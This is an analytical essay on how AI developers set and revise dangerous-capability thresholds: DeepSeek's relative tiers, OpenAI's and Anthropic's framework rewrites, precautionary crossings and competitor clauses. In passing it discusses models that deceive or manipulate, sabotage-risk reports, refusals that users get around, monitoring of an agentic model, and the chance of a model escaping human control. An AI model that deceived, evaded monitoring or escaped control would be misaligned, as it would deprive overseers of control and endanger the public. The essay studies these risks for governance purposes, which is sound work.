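The five red lines across the four domains come from a framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory jointly published. 观察者网 reports that the framework defines risk by the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the abilities that enable it. None of these three factors depends on another model's score, so a competitor can't move a red line just by publishing a stronger model. The tiers, which determine how closely DeepSeek examines the red lines, do depend on competitors.

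Suppose that, on the invented scale, the best open-weight model in one domain scores 40, the hosted frontier is at 70 and the red line is at 60, although a real red line is not a single number. If DeepSeek has a model that scores 62, the model falls into L2 and DeepSeek has to carry out a red-line analysis, which should show that the model is over the line.

Now suppose another developer publishes an open-weight model that scores 64. DeepSeek's model, still at 62, drops into L1, where the routine assessment requires no red-line analysis. DeepSeek could still refuse to publish the model under the general rule on unacceptable risk, but it no longer has to do the analysis most likely to reveal that risk. The easier treatment makes sense if the model is judged by the risk it adds, since a stronger model is already available. But a model can be below the strongest open-weight model and still be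 over a red line.

DeepSeek's own releases can have the same effect on its later models. If it publishes an L2 model that becomes the strongest available in a domain, any slightly weaker successor will be L1 in that domain.

The boundary between L2 and L3 moves with the hosted frontier. If the frontier rises from 70 to 85, a DeepSeek model that scores 72 moves from L3 to L2. DeepSeek still has to analyse the red lines and get the committee's approval, but the explicit ban on publishing without a documented margin no longer applies. If a hosted rival refuses hacking tests and testers don't get round the refusals, it will score low. DeepSeek would then place the frontier too low and put too many of its own models in L3, which errs on the side of caution. Testing open-weight rivals too weakly would have a similar effect at the lower boundary.

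The policy protects against drift better than a purely relative rule would. DeepSeek has to examine the red lines whenever it is about to advance the open frontier, so each of the five steps in the earlier example would trigger an analysis. However, the policy does not require an analysis for models that follow after another developer has crossed a red line.

### Ways to limit the total rise

One possible correction is to count ease of use as well as scores. Suppose a model that scores 50 needs a roomful of expensive processors, and a new one scores 48 but runs on a laptop. The formula gives the new model a marginal risk of zero, although it may give thousands more people access to the ability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison used only test scores and left out factors such as how easy a model is to run and fine-tune, or how often it makes things up.

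Counting these factors would catch some releases that a comparison of scores misses. It would not stop the gradual rise, because developers can also judge ease of use by comparison with other models. If each new model is only slightly cheaper or simpler to use than the last, each will seem to add little.

Another approach is to keep a running total. According to 程, DeepSeek records each identified harm's severity and likelihood, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions. For the fourth release in the earlier table, the marginal contribution is 5 points and the cumulative contribution is 20, but only the cumulative figure shows that the releases have together reached the danger level.

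The record's usefulness depends on which releases DeepSeek counts in the total. If two developers alternate in making the four releases and each counts only its own, each will record 10 points while the frontier rises by 20. Counting every developer's releases from a fixed date avoids this. The record also needs a limit, or a developer can note the growing total each time and publish anyway. Once the total covers every developer and has a limit, it amounts to an absolute line, since allowing a rise of at most 20 points from 40 is the same as setting a ceiling at 60.

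Developers could instead add that ceiling openly and keep the comparison for models below it. In the example, the first three releases would go ahead and the fourth would not. The comparison would still block sudden jumps, and the ceiling would stop small steps from adding up to a dangerous model. OpenAI judged gpt-oss this way, and Wallace and colleagues recommend considering both kinds of risk for open-weight releases generally.

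The main objection to a ceiling is that a company that withholds a model scoring 62 loses users and prevents little harm if another developer has already published one that scores 64. This problem made marginal risk attractive in the first place. A ceiling is most useful before anyone has crossed it. When the strongest open-weight model scores 55, withholding one that scores 62 keeps that level of ability from everyone who would have downloaded it.

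This is a reason for developers to agree on a common limit, and Özcan and colleagues call for common standards under which more capable models face stricter conditions. They suggest that in the most sensitive fields, some models' weights might be available only to verified users. They would judge whether a level of capability is safe to release "under current conditions", so their standards could loosen if defences improved. That seems reasonable as long as the standards loosen because protection has improved, not simply because another dangerous model has appeared.

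DeepSeek could also close the gap in its own policy by requiring a red-line analysis for L1 models whenever the strongest open-weight model is near or past a red line. It would then sometimes withhold a model weaker than one already openly available, which is a real drawback for a company committed to open weights.

Someone must still judge how close a model is to a fixed red line. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement without numerical limits, and hasn't committed to publishing its full analyses of safety margins for top-tier models. DeepSeek does plan to state in each model's documentation which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish. Outsiders could learn from this that DeepSeek found the margin sufficient, but perhaps not how large it was or whether it had shrunk since the previous release. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep to their own rules when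 safety conflicts with business.

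## How developers have rewritten their thresholds

Developers write their own safety frameworks and can change them. OpenAI and Anthropic have been revising theirs the longest, because they published the first frameworks in 2023. OpenAI replaced its original text in April 2025. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them between February and July 2026. Both companies give reasons for their changes, so outsiders can compare the old and new wording and judge whether the reasons are sound.

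### A test for revisions

A revision loosens a threshold if any model that would have triggered safeguards under the old text would not trigger them under the new one, even if the developer calls the change a clarification. A revision can also tighten a threshold by covering models that the old text did not. The same revision can do both, because thresholds written in words usually combine several conditions, and a developer can relax one while tightening another.

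Revisions can affect the result in four ways:

- A clarification picks one of several readings that the old text allowed. It loosens the line if fewer models meet the chosen reading.
- Raising a level means that a model needs more ability, or a more specific kind of ability, to cross the line.
- Dropping a category frees every model whose only dangerous ability falls within it.
- Weakening the response leaves the line in place but reduces what the developer must do once a model crosses it.

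The response to a crossed threshold matters especially for open-weight models, because only withholding the weights reliably keeps a dangerous model from people who would misuse it. Replacing "do not release" with "add monitoring" may leave a hosted model about as safe as before, but it removes an open-weight model's main protection.

The test is less reliable when a threshold is worded vaguely. OpenAI's High threshold in biology requires meaningful help to novices, and the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. OpenAI could decide one year that a model that enables 1% of novices crosses the threshold, and the next year that it does not, without changing the wording.

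### OpenAI's move from four levels to two

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and called it a living document. That framework rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in each risk category. The April 2025 version keeps only High and Critical. High covers abilities that amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers abilities that open new ones. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that each remaining level corresponds to specific commitments.

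Removing Low and Medium passes the test, because OpenAI could already release models rated Medium. But it also removed information, since under the 2025 framework a model just short of High gets the same rating as one with hardly any dangerous ability. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the lower levels gave people a scale for thinking about how dangerous different models were. This loss matters more for open-weight models, because outsiders want to know how much more improvement would push a released model over the line.

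Another change made the framework stricter. In 2023 OpenAI planned to check its safeguards by rerunning the dangerous-capability tests with the safeguards in place. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes this as inadequate, because a model with High ability could look safe by refusing plain questions in a test and still answer a user who knows how to get around its refusals. The 2025 framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses. This is a better way to judge open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals.

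OpenAI also weakened a promise about outside checks. The 2023 text committed it to having qualified, independent third parties audit its results. The 2025 text provides for outside evaluation when OpenAI decides that a release warrants it. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had ignored the original commitment, which makes the new one weaker but more honest. The post makes a similar complaint about a 2023 promise to test versions fine-tuned for misuse. OpenAI did carry out such tests for gpt-oss, four months after the rewrite.

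The framework does govern the release of weights, which OpenAI lists among the changes that call for a new assessment when the existing reports on a model no longer reasonably apply. Models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one already judged below High are an exception, and ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to think their abilities have grown significantly. This saves work on small changes, but it relies on someone noticing the larger ones.

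### Categories that OpenAI dropped

Persuasion does not meet the test. In the 2023 framework, a model reached Critical in this category if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. In May 2025, a model with this ability but no other dangerous one would have triggered nothing under the new framework.

OpenAI gave two reasons. Persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and it thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations into misuse.

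Mowshowitz found the argument unconvincing. He accepted that persuasion needs a response from society but thought OpenAI should still track it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports dropping the category but notes some remaining concern about models that manipulate or deceive.

OpenAI's position is defensible for hosted models, because it can still investigate an influence campaign and close the accounts behind it. It cannot do this for an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. The measures OpenAI offered in place of the threshold therefore cover its hosted products much better than gpt-oss.

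The category has since partly returned. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach. The new document includes "harmful manipulation", which covers election interference and influence operations, but OpenAI (2026) calls its approach to this risk exploratory and sets no capability levels for it. OpenAI also suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it, which again assumes that the developer can see how people use the model.

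OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the risks it tracks most closely to a list of "research categories", which it studies without setting a High or Critical threshold. It reasoned that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. The difficulty of getting materials is a reason to expect less harm, but the difficulty of studying the problem makes the risk more uncertain and is no reason to think a model is safe.

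This follows from how OpenAI now chooses its categories. It tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring a risk to be measurable keeps the framework practical, but it also allows OpenAI to stop tracking a danger because the tests for it are poor. The nuclear category has not disappeared entirely, since the framework suggests stronger safeguards, in consultation with the US government, if a model shows a worrying nuclear ability.

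The rewrite also split up a category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI still tracks whether a model can speed up AI research. It moved two other abilities, acting alone over long periods and surviving and spreading without human help, to the research list because it thought the explanations of how they would cause harm were not developed enough. A model with either of these abilities, but none that OpenAI still tracks, would now trigger fewer requirements than before.

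OpenAI's 2026 legal framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. But the legal framework's second and third tiers in biology repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical wording almost exactly, so a model below High in one document is below the second tier in the other. A company can therefore greatly change its official definition of catastrophe without changing which models it treats as dangerous.

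### Anthropic's changes to what follows a crossing

Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, and its policy on weights is mainly about protecting them from theft. The policy still matters for open-weight models because other developers have borrowed from it and because Anthropic publishes an unusually full record of changes to it. The table applies the test to the main changes. "ASL-3" is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards that includes stronger security for the weights and filters against requests for help with weapons.

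| Version | Main change | Would a model that triggered safeguards before still trigger them? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | The ability to copy itself and adapt without human help now leads to more testing | Not automatically |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Yes, and some others would too |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Yes, but the safeguards are weaker |
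| 3.0, February 2026 | The most demanding safeguards become recommendations to the whole industry | Largely, but with weaker commitments |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of help with novel weapons | Some would not, and some others would |
| 3.4, July 2026 | New definition of accelerated AI research | Possibly not |

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy relaxed some requirements that the company had failed to meet. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists several shortfalls from the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the required buffer between a model and the line. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting these lapses, but the new version doubled the time between full rounds of testing to six months and replaced the numerical buffer with informal estimates.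 Anthropic argued, plausibly, that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing and that nobody could predict the right buffer with confidence.

In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded insiders because the danger it feared in biology came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely if someone found a general way around the filters than if an employee stole the weights. Publishing the weights would cause this directly, so by Anthropic's reasoning, open release would be among the worst things a developer could do with a model over this line.

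Version 3.0 went much further. The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* begins with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, describes this more concretely as a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

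For each threshold, the new version lists the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and those that it thinks every leading developer should adopt. Anthropic's separate safety roadmap contains public goals that the company will grade itself against, but it states that these are "not hard commitments".

How much this weakens the policy depends on the threshold. For models that help people with a basic technical education make known weapons, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons, the 2025 text called for safeguards beyond ASL-3. The closest equivalent in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, is a threshold for help with novel weapons for groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. For models that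 cross it, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses. The tougher standard, which would probably require security strong enough to resist very capable state-backed attackers, is only in the recommendations to the industry.

Anthropic said that one company cannot control the total risk when others keep building powerful models. It also said that specific lists of future controls had proved too rigid, and that it preferred to focus on what argument a developer must make for a model's safety. A requirement to make a strong argument can adapt to new evidence, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when a company has failed to meet it.

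In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The criticism holds even if the new policy is better. A promise is useful partly because employees, customers and governments can plan around it, which they can't do if the company drops it when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic has replied in effect that it always intended the policy to change. That is true of the document as a whole, but a reader of the 2025 text could reasonably have expected its opening commitment to stay.

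### Two thresholds with new definitions

In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The new version differs from the old one in several ways.

| Part of the definition | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Since version 3.3, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Takes the place of scarce human experts |
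| Whom it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | A well-resourced team that would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists |
| Activity | Creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | The whole process of designing and deploying a new weapon |
| Possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Suppose a model gives a team of experts significant help towards a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19 but cannot replace a leading specialist. It would meet the old threshold but not the new one. A model that can replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, would meet only the new threshold. Neither version is stricter in every case, so the overall effect depends on which sort of model developers are more likely to build.

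A model will probably be able to help experts significantly before it can replace them. If so, the revision raises the threshold in practice. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts scarce expertise as a reasonable main concern but worries about looking only at that route. The new wording is clearer, since evaluators can ask whether a team still needs the specialist, while "significantly help" leaves almost everything to judgement.

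Anthropic's threshold for AI research has changed more often. It marks the point at which AI speeds up AI development so much that other dangers could arrive with little warning. Version 3.0 placed it where a model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Some readers were unsure whether this meant doubling the pace at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the pace of improvement and described the change as a clarification. The line is harder to cross on this reading, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to finish their experiments. A model could therefore double their productivity without doubling the pace of improvement. Such a model would have crossed the line on the other reading of the old text.

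Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress, automated research is plausibly a major cause, and the doubling seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

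Doubling the rate is a demanding standard because gains in AI multiply. In Anthropic's example, training compute and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 9. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for a factor of 9 × 9, or 81. In general, if a normal year multiplies effective compute by m, a year at double the rate multiplies it by m².

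The baseline also changed. Version 3.0 fixed it at the pace of 2018 to 2024. Version 3.4 requires a pace twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Suppose the old pace was 1 unit a year, and better funding and more computers later raised it to 1.4 without significant help from AI. The threshold would then rise from 2 units to 2.8, so a pace of 2.4 would meet the old definition but not the new one. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused a speed-up in 2025, so this may be close to what happened.

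Anthropic also ruled out a case that had come up in discussion, in which progress slows for other reasons and AI makes up the difference. If the pace stays at 1 unit when it would otherwise have fallen to 0.5, AI has doubled the rate, but Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold because nothing suggests that runaway progress is about to begin. This exclusion fits the threshold's purpose, but it also leaves out a situation in which AI already does a large share of the research.

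Other parts of the July text make the threshold easier to meet. Anthropic can act on what it expects as well as what it has seen, and automation only has to be a plausible cause. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and the four months of edits are evidence of that difficulty.

### Treating a line as crossed without proof

Developers have also made their thresholds more cautious, often without changing the text. In 2025, OpenAI treated its hosted ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, although it lacked definitive evidence that the product could help a novice in the way the threshold describes. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

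These standards can put the same model on opposite sides of a line. Suppose the line is at 60 and a model scores 52, with a possible error of 10 points either way. A developer that waits for proof of danger will treat the model as below the line, while one that asks for proof of safety will treat it as above, because its true score could be 62.

Anthropic applied the same reasoning in May 2025, when it introduced ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk in biology was low. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its AI-research threshold, but admitted that it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out a crossing. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. Acting before a model formally crosses a threshold avoids an argument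 over exactly where the model stands.

OpenAI took a similar step in cybersecurity in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored all the model's work as an agent, including during training and testing, and paused internal uses that did not yet meet the new security rules.

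Once a model reaches Critical, the Preparedness Framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical and took strong precautions without stating that the model had crossed the threshold. Acting early was better than waiting for certainty, but the framework does not specify whether "cannot rule out" triggers the full response or a lighter one.

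On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its AI-research threshold. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks. It based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on the performance of its current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the company's overall direction.

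Zinner compares three drafts of Anthropic's paragraph on the threshold. In October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met and removed the statement that none of its current models exceeded it. This sequence supports the decision to allow forecasts, since a company that tends to notice acceleration late should not wait until measurements are finished.

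An outside evaluation had already suggested that Anthropic's models were close to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against the required 2, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. When a result is this close, small changes in how the threshold is defined could determine whether a model has crossed it.

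Outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers move faster. Declaring a line crossed early invites less suspicion than declaring it uncrossed, because the company takes on obligations by doing so. But without the missing evidence, outsiders still cannot judge whether the company should have acted sooner.

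The policy's obligations include ambitious security research, complete records of important AI development work, systematic checks on how Claude behaves, and public reports that outsiders review. It does not automatically require Anthropic to stop. On 30 November the company nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Since April, the policy has explicitly said that Anthropic may pause even when none of its commitments requires it.

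Precaution requires a developer of open-weight models to give up more. When OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High, it could add safeguards and keep selling the product. If it had treated gpt-oss the same way, it would have had to withhold the weights. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights therefore has a stronger reason, when in doubt, to conclude that the model is below the threshold, even though its mistakes are harder to correct. OpenAI made a serious attempt to resolve its doubts about gpt-oss with evidence by training the model for misuse.

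### When a developer can justify raising a line

Mowshowitz argues that if developers could only ever tighten their thresholds, they would set weak ones at the start, knowing they could never correct one that was too strict. He accepts that good evidence can justify a more lenient rule, but thinks companies should need much stronger evidence than they do now, especially when a model is about to cross the line. He also thinks they should sometimes keep following a rule they have come to regard as mistaken. Otherwise, he expects a company to adjust its threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

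Better knowledge of the threat can be a good reason to change a threshold. Anthropic concluded in 2024 that models able to copy themselves and adapt at the level it had first considered did not need ASL-3 safeguards. If the old threshold covered harmless models, keeping it would have directed effort at the wrong problem. But such a claim needs evidence that others can examine. The public changelog covers the novel-weapons revision in a single clause, although Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on it. A convincing case would show which models the old definition covered by mistake, and why the routes the new one omits are unlikely to cause comparable harm.

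Stronger defences could also justify a higher line. If most organisations repaired software flaws within hours, a model that finds such flaws would do less damage. None of the revisions by OpenAI or Anthropic described here is based on stronger defences. The companies' reasons concern how harm is defined, how hard it is to measure, how plausible particular attacks are and how other developers behave. Even if a company is right on all these points, the public could be just as exposed as before.

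The timing of a revision affects how much trust it deserves. Anthropic's redefinition of the AI-research threshold took effect on 8 July 2026, one week before the date for which METR thought a crossing plausible. Anthropic also decided to exclude sophisticated insiders in the same month that it first used ASL-3. This timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was avoiding its own rules, because companies often find the flaws in a definition only when they try to apply it. But it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a revision is a correction or an excuse. That would be much easier to judge if the company published the result under both the old and the new wording.

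For open weights, the evidence also has to stay valid for longer. Suppose a developer raises its line from 60 to 80, publishes a model that scores 70, and learns a year later that the original line was right. If the model were hosted, the developer could restore the line and add safeguards or withdraw the model. If its weights were open, restoring the line would protect people only from later releases. A temporary improvement in defences, or a theory of the threat that experts still dispute, might therefore justify looser rules for a hosted service but not the release of weights.

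## Whether competition pushes the lines upward

One of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026 was the behaviour of other developers. If competition regularly has this effect, capability lines will tend to rise even when nobody has learned anything new about the danger. The argument has four premises:

1. Once a rival has released a dangerous model without safeguards, a similar release by another developer adds less harm.
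2. Safety frameworks let developers change their requirements in response.
3. Commercial or national rivalry makes developers use that freedom.
4. When they use it repeatedly, the risk they accept goes up.

With relative lines, small steps add up if developers keep responding to one another. Whether they do depends on what their frameworks allow and why they change those frameworks.

### What six frameworks allow

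A competitor clause lets a developer change its requirements because of what rivals release. In the GovAI brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) looked for such clauses in the frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six referred to competitors' models, openly or by implication.

| Company | What a rival or an existing tool has to do | What could then change |
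|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards |
| OpenAI | Reach High or Critical without comparable safeguards | OpenAI could adjust the safeguards it requires |
| Google DeepMind | Offer similar abilities publicly with weaker security | Google DeepMind may lower its security levels |
| Meta | Make the same attack possible without Meta's model | Meta's model does not meet the critical threshold |
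| Microsoft | Already give users similar help | Microsoft may judge that its model adds less |
| Amazon | Already give users similar help | Amazon's model may fall below the threshold |

Anthropic and OpenAI kept the threshold but allowed a weaker response when a model crosses it. Meta made the comparison part of the threshold, so a rival's release can determine whether Meta's model crosses it. Microsoft's and Amazon's wording could work the same way, although Amazon refers only to "publicly available research or existing tools", which may not include other companies' models.

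Under Meta's definition, two equally dangerous models can each fall below the threshold because the other is available. If an attacker could use either one, the attack would still happen without Meta's model, so that model does not meet the threshold. A rival with the same definition would clear its own model for the same reason. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who falls ill after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each owner can argue that its own precautions would not have prevented the illness, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

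### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can adjust its own requirements for that kind of risk, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
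- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one, though it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". This slightly overstates the change, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do before safeguards are added. The clause about rivals' releases also still requires some safeguards.

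The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far standards can fall. Suppose the strength of safeguards runs from 0 to 100, OpenAI requires 80, and a rival releases a comparable model at 20. OpenAI and any other company with the same clause could drop to 25, but they would have to stay above 20, the level set by the least careful developer. They also could not lower their safeguards until another developer had released a model without comparable ones. Williams and colleagues warn that one such developer could lead many others to lower their safeguards at the same time, which would be much faster than the gradual rise in the earlier examples.

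The same condition is harder to meet for open-weight models. If OpenAI answered a rival's open release by publishing its own weights, users could run either model without the company's filters, so OpenAI's safeguards could hardly be "more protective". OpenAI could perhaps argue that it had filtered hazardous material out of its training data more thoroughly. Otherwise, the clause seems to allow OpenAI to weaken the safeguards on its hosted models in response to an open release, but not to publish weights itself.

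### How Anthropic reversed its clause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. The October 2024 version dropped the emergency requirement. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

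The current policy reverses this. Anthropic follows its own company plan by default, and an appendix lists the situations in which competitors' behaviour obliges it to do more. The table compares the two approaches.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One has passed the threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | Follows its company plan |
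| Their safeguards are unclear | Must keep its full safeguards | Follows its company plan and uses its best judgement |
| All can make a strong case that their models are safe | Must keep its full safeguards | Must match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| None will soon have a comparable model | Must keep its full safeguards | Must make a strong case for safety, and delay if necessary |

The second row shows the most important difference. A company seldom knows exactly what safeguards its rivals have, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. In such cases, the strict requirements stayed in force under the old policy but remain recommendations under the new one.

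The obligations in the last two rows cover only "highly capable" models, a term that Anthropic ties to its threshold for AI research. It declared that threshold met in November 2026, so the appendix may already apply. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With rivals that close, Anthropic would find it hard to claim a secure lead, and it would not have to match its competitors until it had strong evidence about every relevant one.

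### Whether anyone has used a clause

No company is known to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any adjustment, so if it keeps that promise, the lack of a known announcement is some evidence that it has made none. Anthropic's current policy describes a situation in which careful developers pause while careless ones continue, and says this "has not yet arisen".

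The lack of a public case is weaker evidence about companies that build the comparison with rivals' models into their thresholds. Meta would not have to invoke a rival's release. It would find that its model did not "uniquely enable" an attack, record the model as below the critical threshold, and release it. Outsiders would see an ordinary safety assessment and might never learn that the result depended on a rival's model.

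The fourth premise requires companies to use the clauses repeatedly. This is therefore still a prediction for OpenAI and Anthropic, but the other companies could already have done it without leaving evidence.

### When a rival's release lowers the added harm

The clauses are based on the assumption that an attacker who can use a rival's unprotected model gains little from a second one. According to Williams and colleagues, this is true of deliberate misuse only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

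Open-weight models meet some of these conditions better than others. Attackers can easily find out about a popular one. But switching from a hosted service to downloaded weights takes equipment and some skill, so an attacker who already uses a well-known hosted model may keep using it. If the company that runs it then weakens its filters because a dangerous open-weight model exists, that attacker gains help they might never have sought elsewhere.

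The assumption is much weaker for accidents. Suppose a rival's chatbot has 100 million users and gives dangerous medical advice to one in a million, harming about 100 people. If a company with 300 million users lowers its safeguards to the same standard, about 300 more people come to harm, and the rival's release does nothing to reduce that number.

It also fails if the danger is that a model escapes human control. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one event is 1.99% with two such models and 9.6% with ten. Several escaped models might also interact and make matters worse.

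Even where the reasoning is sound, a company can misapply it. It must establish that the rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not add meaningful risk. If it gets any of these wrong, it may relax its safeguards when it should not. Developers sometimes exaggerate their models' abilities, and CAISI found that Z.ai had overstated GLM-5.2's coding ability. Safeguards are hard to judge from outside because companies keep some of them confidential.

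Published weights remove part of this difficulty, since anyone can download the model and test it. An open-weight release is therefore the easiest rival behaviour for a company to confirm, and also the hardest to reverse. If competitor clauses come into use, open-weight models are a likely trigger.

### What companies say about their motives

Williams and colleagues found that none of the frameworks they read in 2025 named competitive disadvantage as a reason for its clause, though they thought companies might well be worried about it. Anthropic has since come close to naming it. In its current policy, it describes a "collective action problem" in which a careful developer that paused alone would leave its least careful rivals to decide how fast AI advances, and could no longer do safety research itself.

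Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change more directly to Time in February 2026, saying he saw little sense in one-sided commitments while competitors were racing ahead. This is the clearest statement that competition affected what a company was willing to promise.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the revision at Anthropic, gave a more mixed account. He described it mainly as correcting design flaws, but also said that political support for slowing AI down had fallen well short of what he and others had hoped. He had expected such policies to work chiefly by leading to regulation. In a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, he had suggested that voluntary commitments include "escape clauses" that would apply if a developer outside them was about to build something more capable. Such provisions were therefore part of the thinking behind safety frameworks before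 most companies had published one.

Both men speak for the company that made the change, and a company could use the argument about collective action to defend almost any loosening, but the argument still deserves an answer. According to a report summarised by Fudan University, a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. The report therefore proposes that leading laboratories in several countries pause together, under the same conditions and with effective verification.

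A simple model shows how far this is right. Suppose the leading developer is g months ahead of the next one and delays a release by t months. If the rival's pace does not change, the world gets the new ability later by:

min(t, g)

If a developer is three months ahead of its rivals, a six-week delay postpones the ability by the full six weeks, but a permanent halt postpones it by only three months. Under the formula, holding back for longer than the lead adds nothing. The actual postponement could be longer, because rivals that learn from the leader's published methods or train on its models' output would slow down too.

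For open weights, g is the distance to the next developer willing to publish. If the strongest open-weight developer is six months ahead of the others, withholding one model gives defenders up to six months to repair software. That may justify a delay even when the developer is sure someone else will eventually publish.

Competition can also favour caution. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and that a company with strict standards may be better prepared for regulation. These benefits are probably larger for a company that sells a hosted service to banks and hospitals than for one that releases its weights openly.

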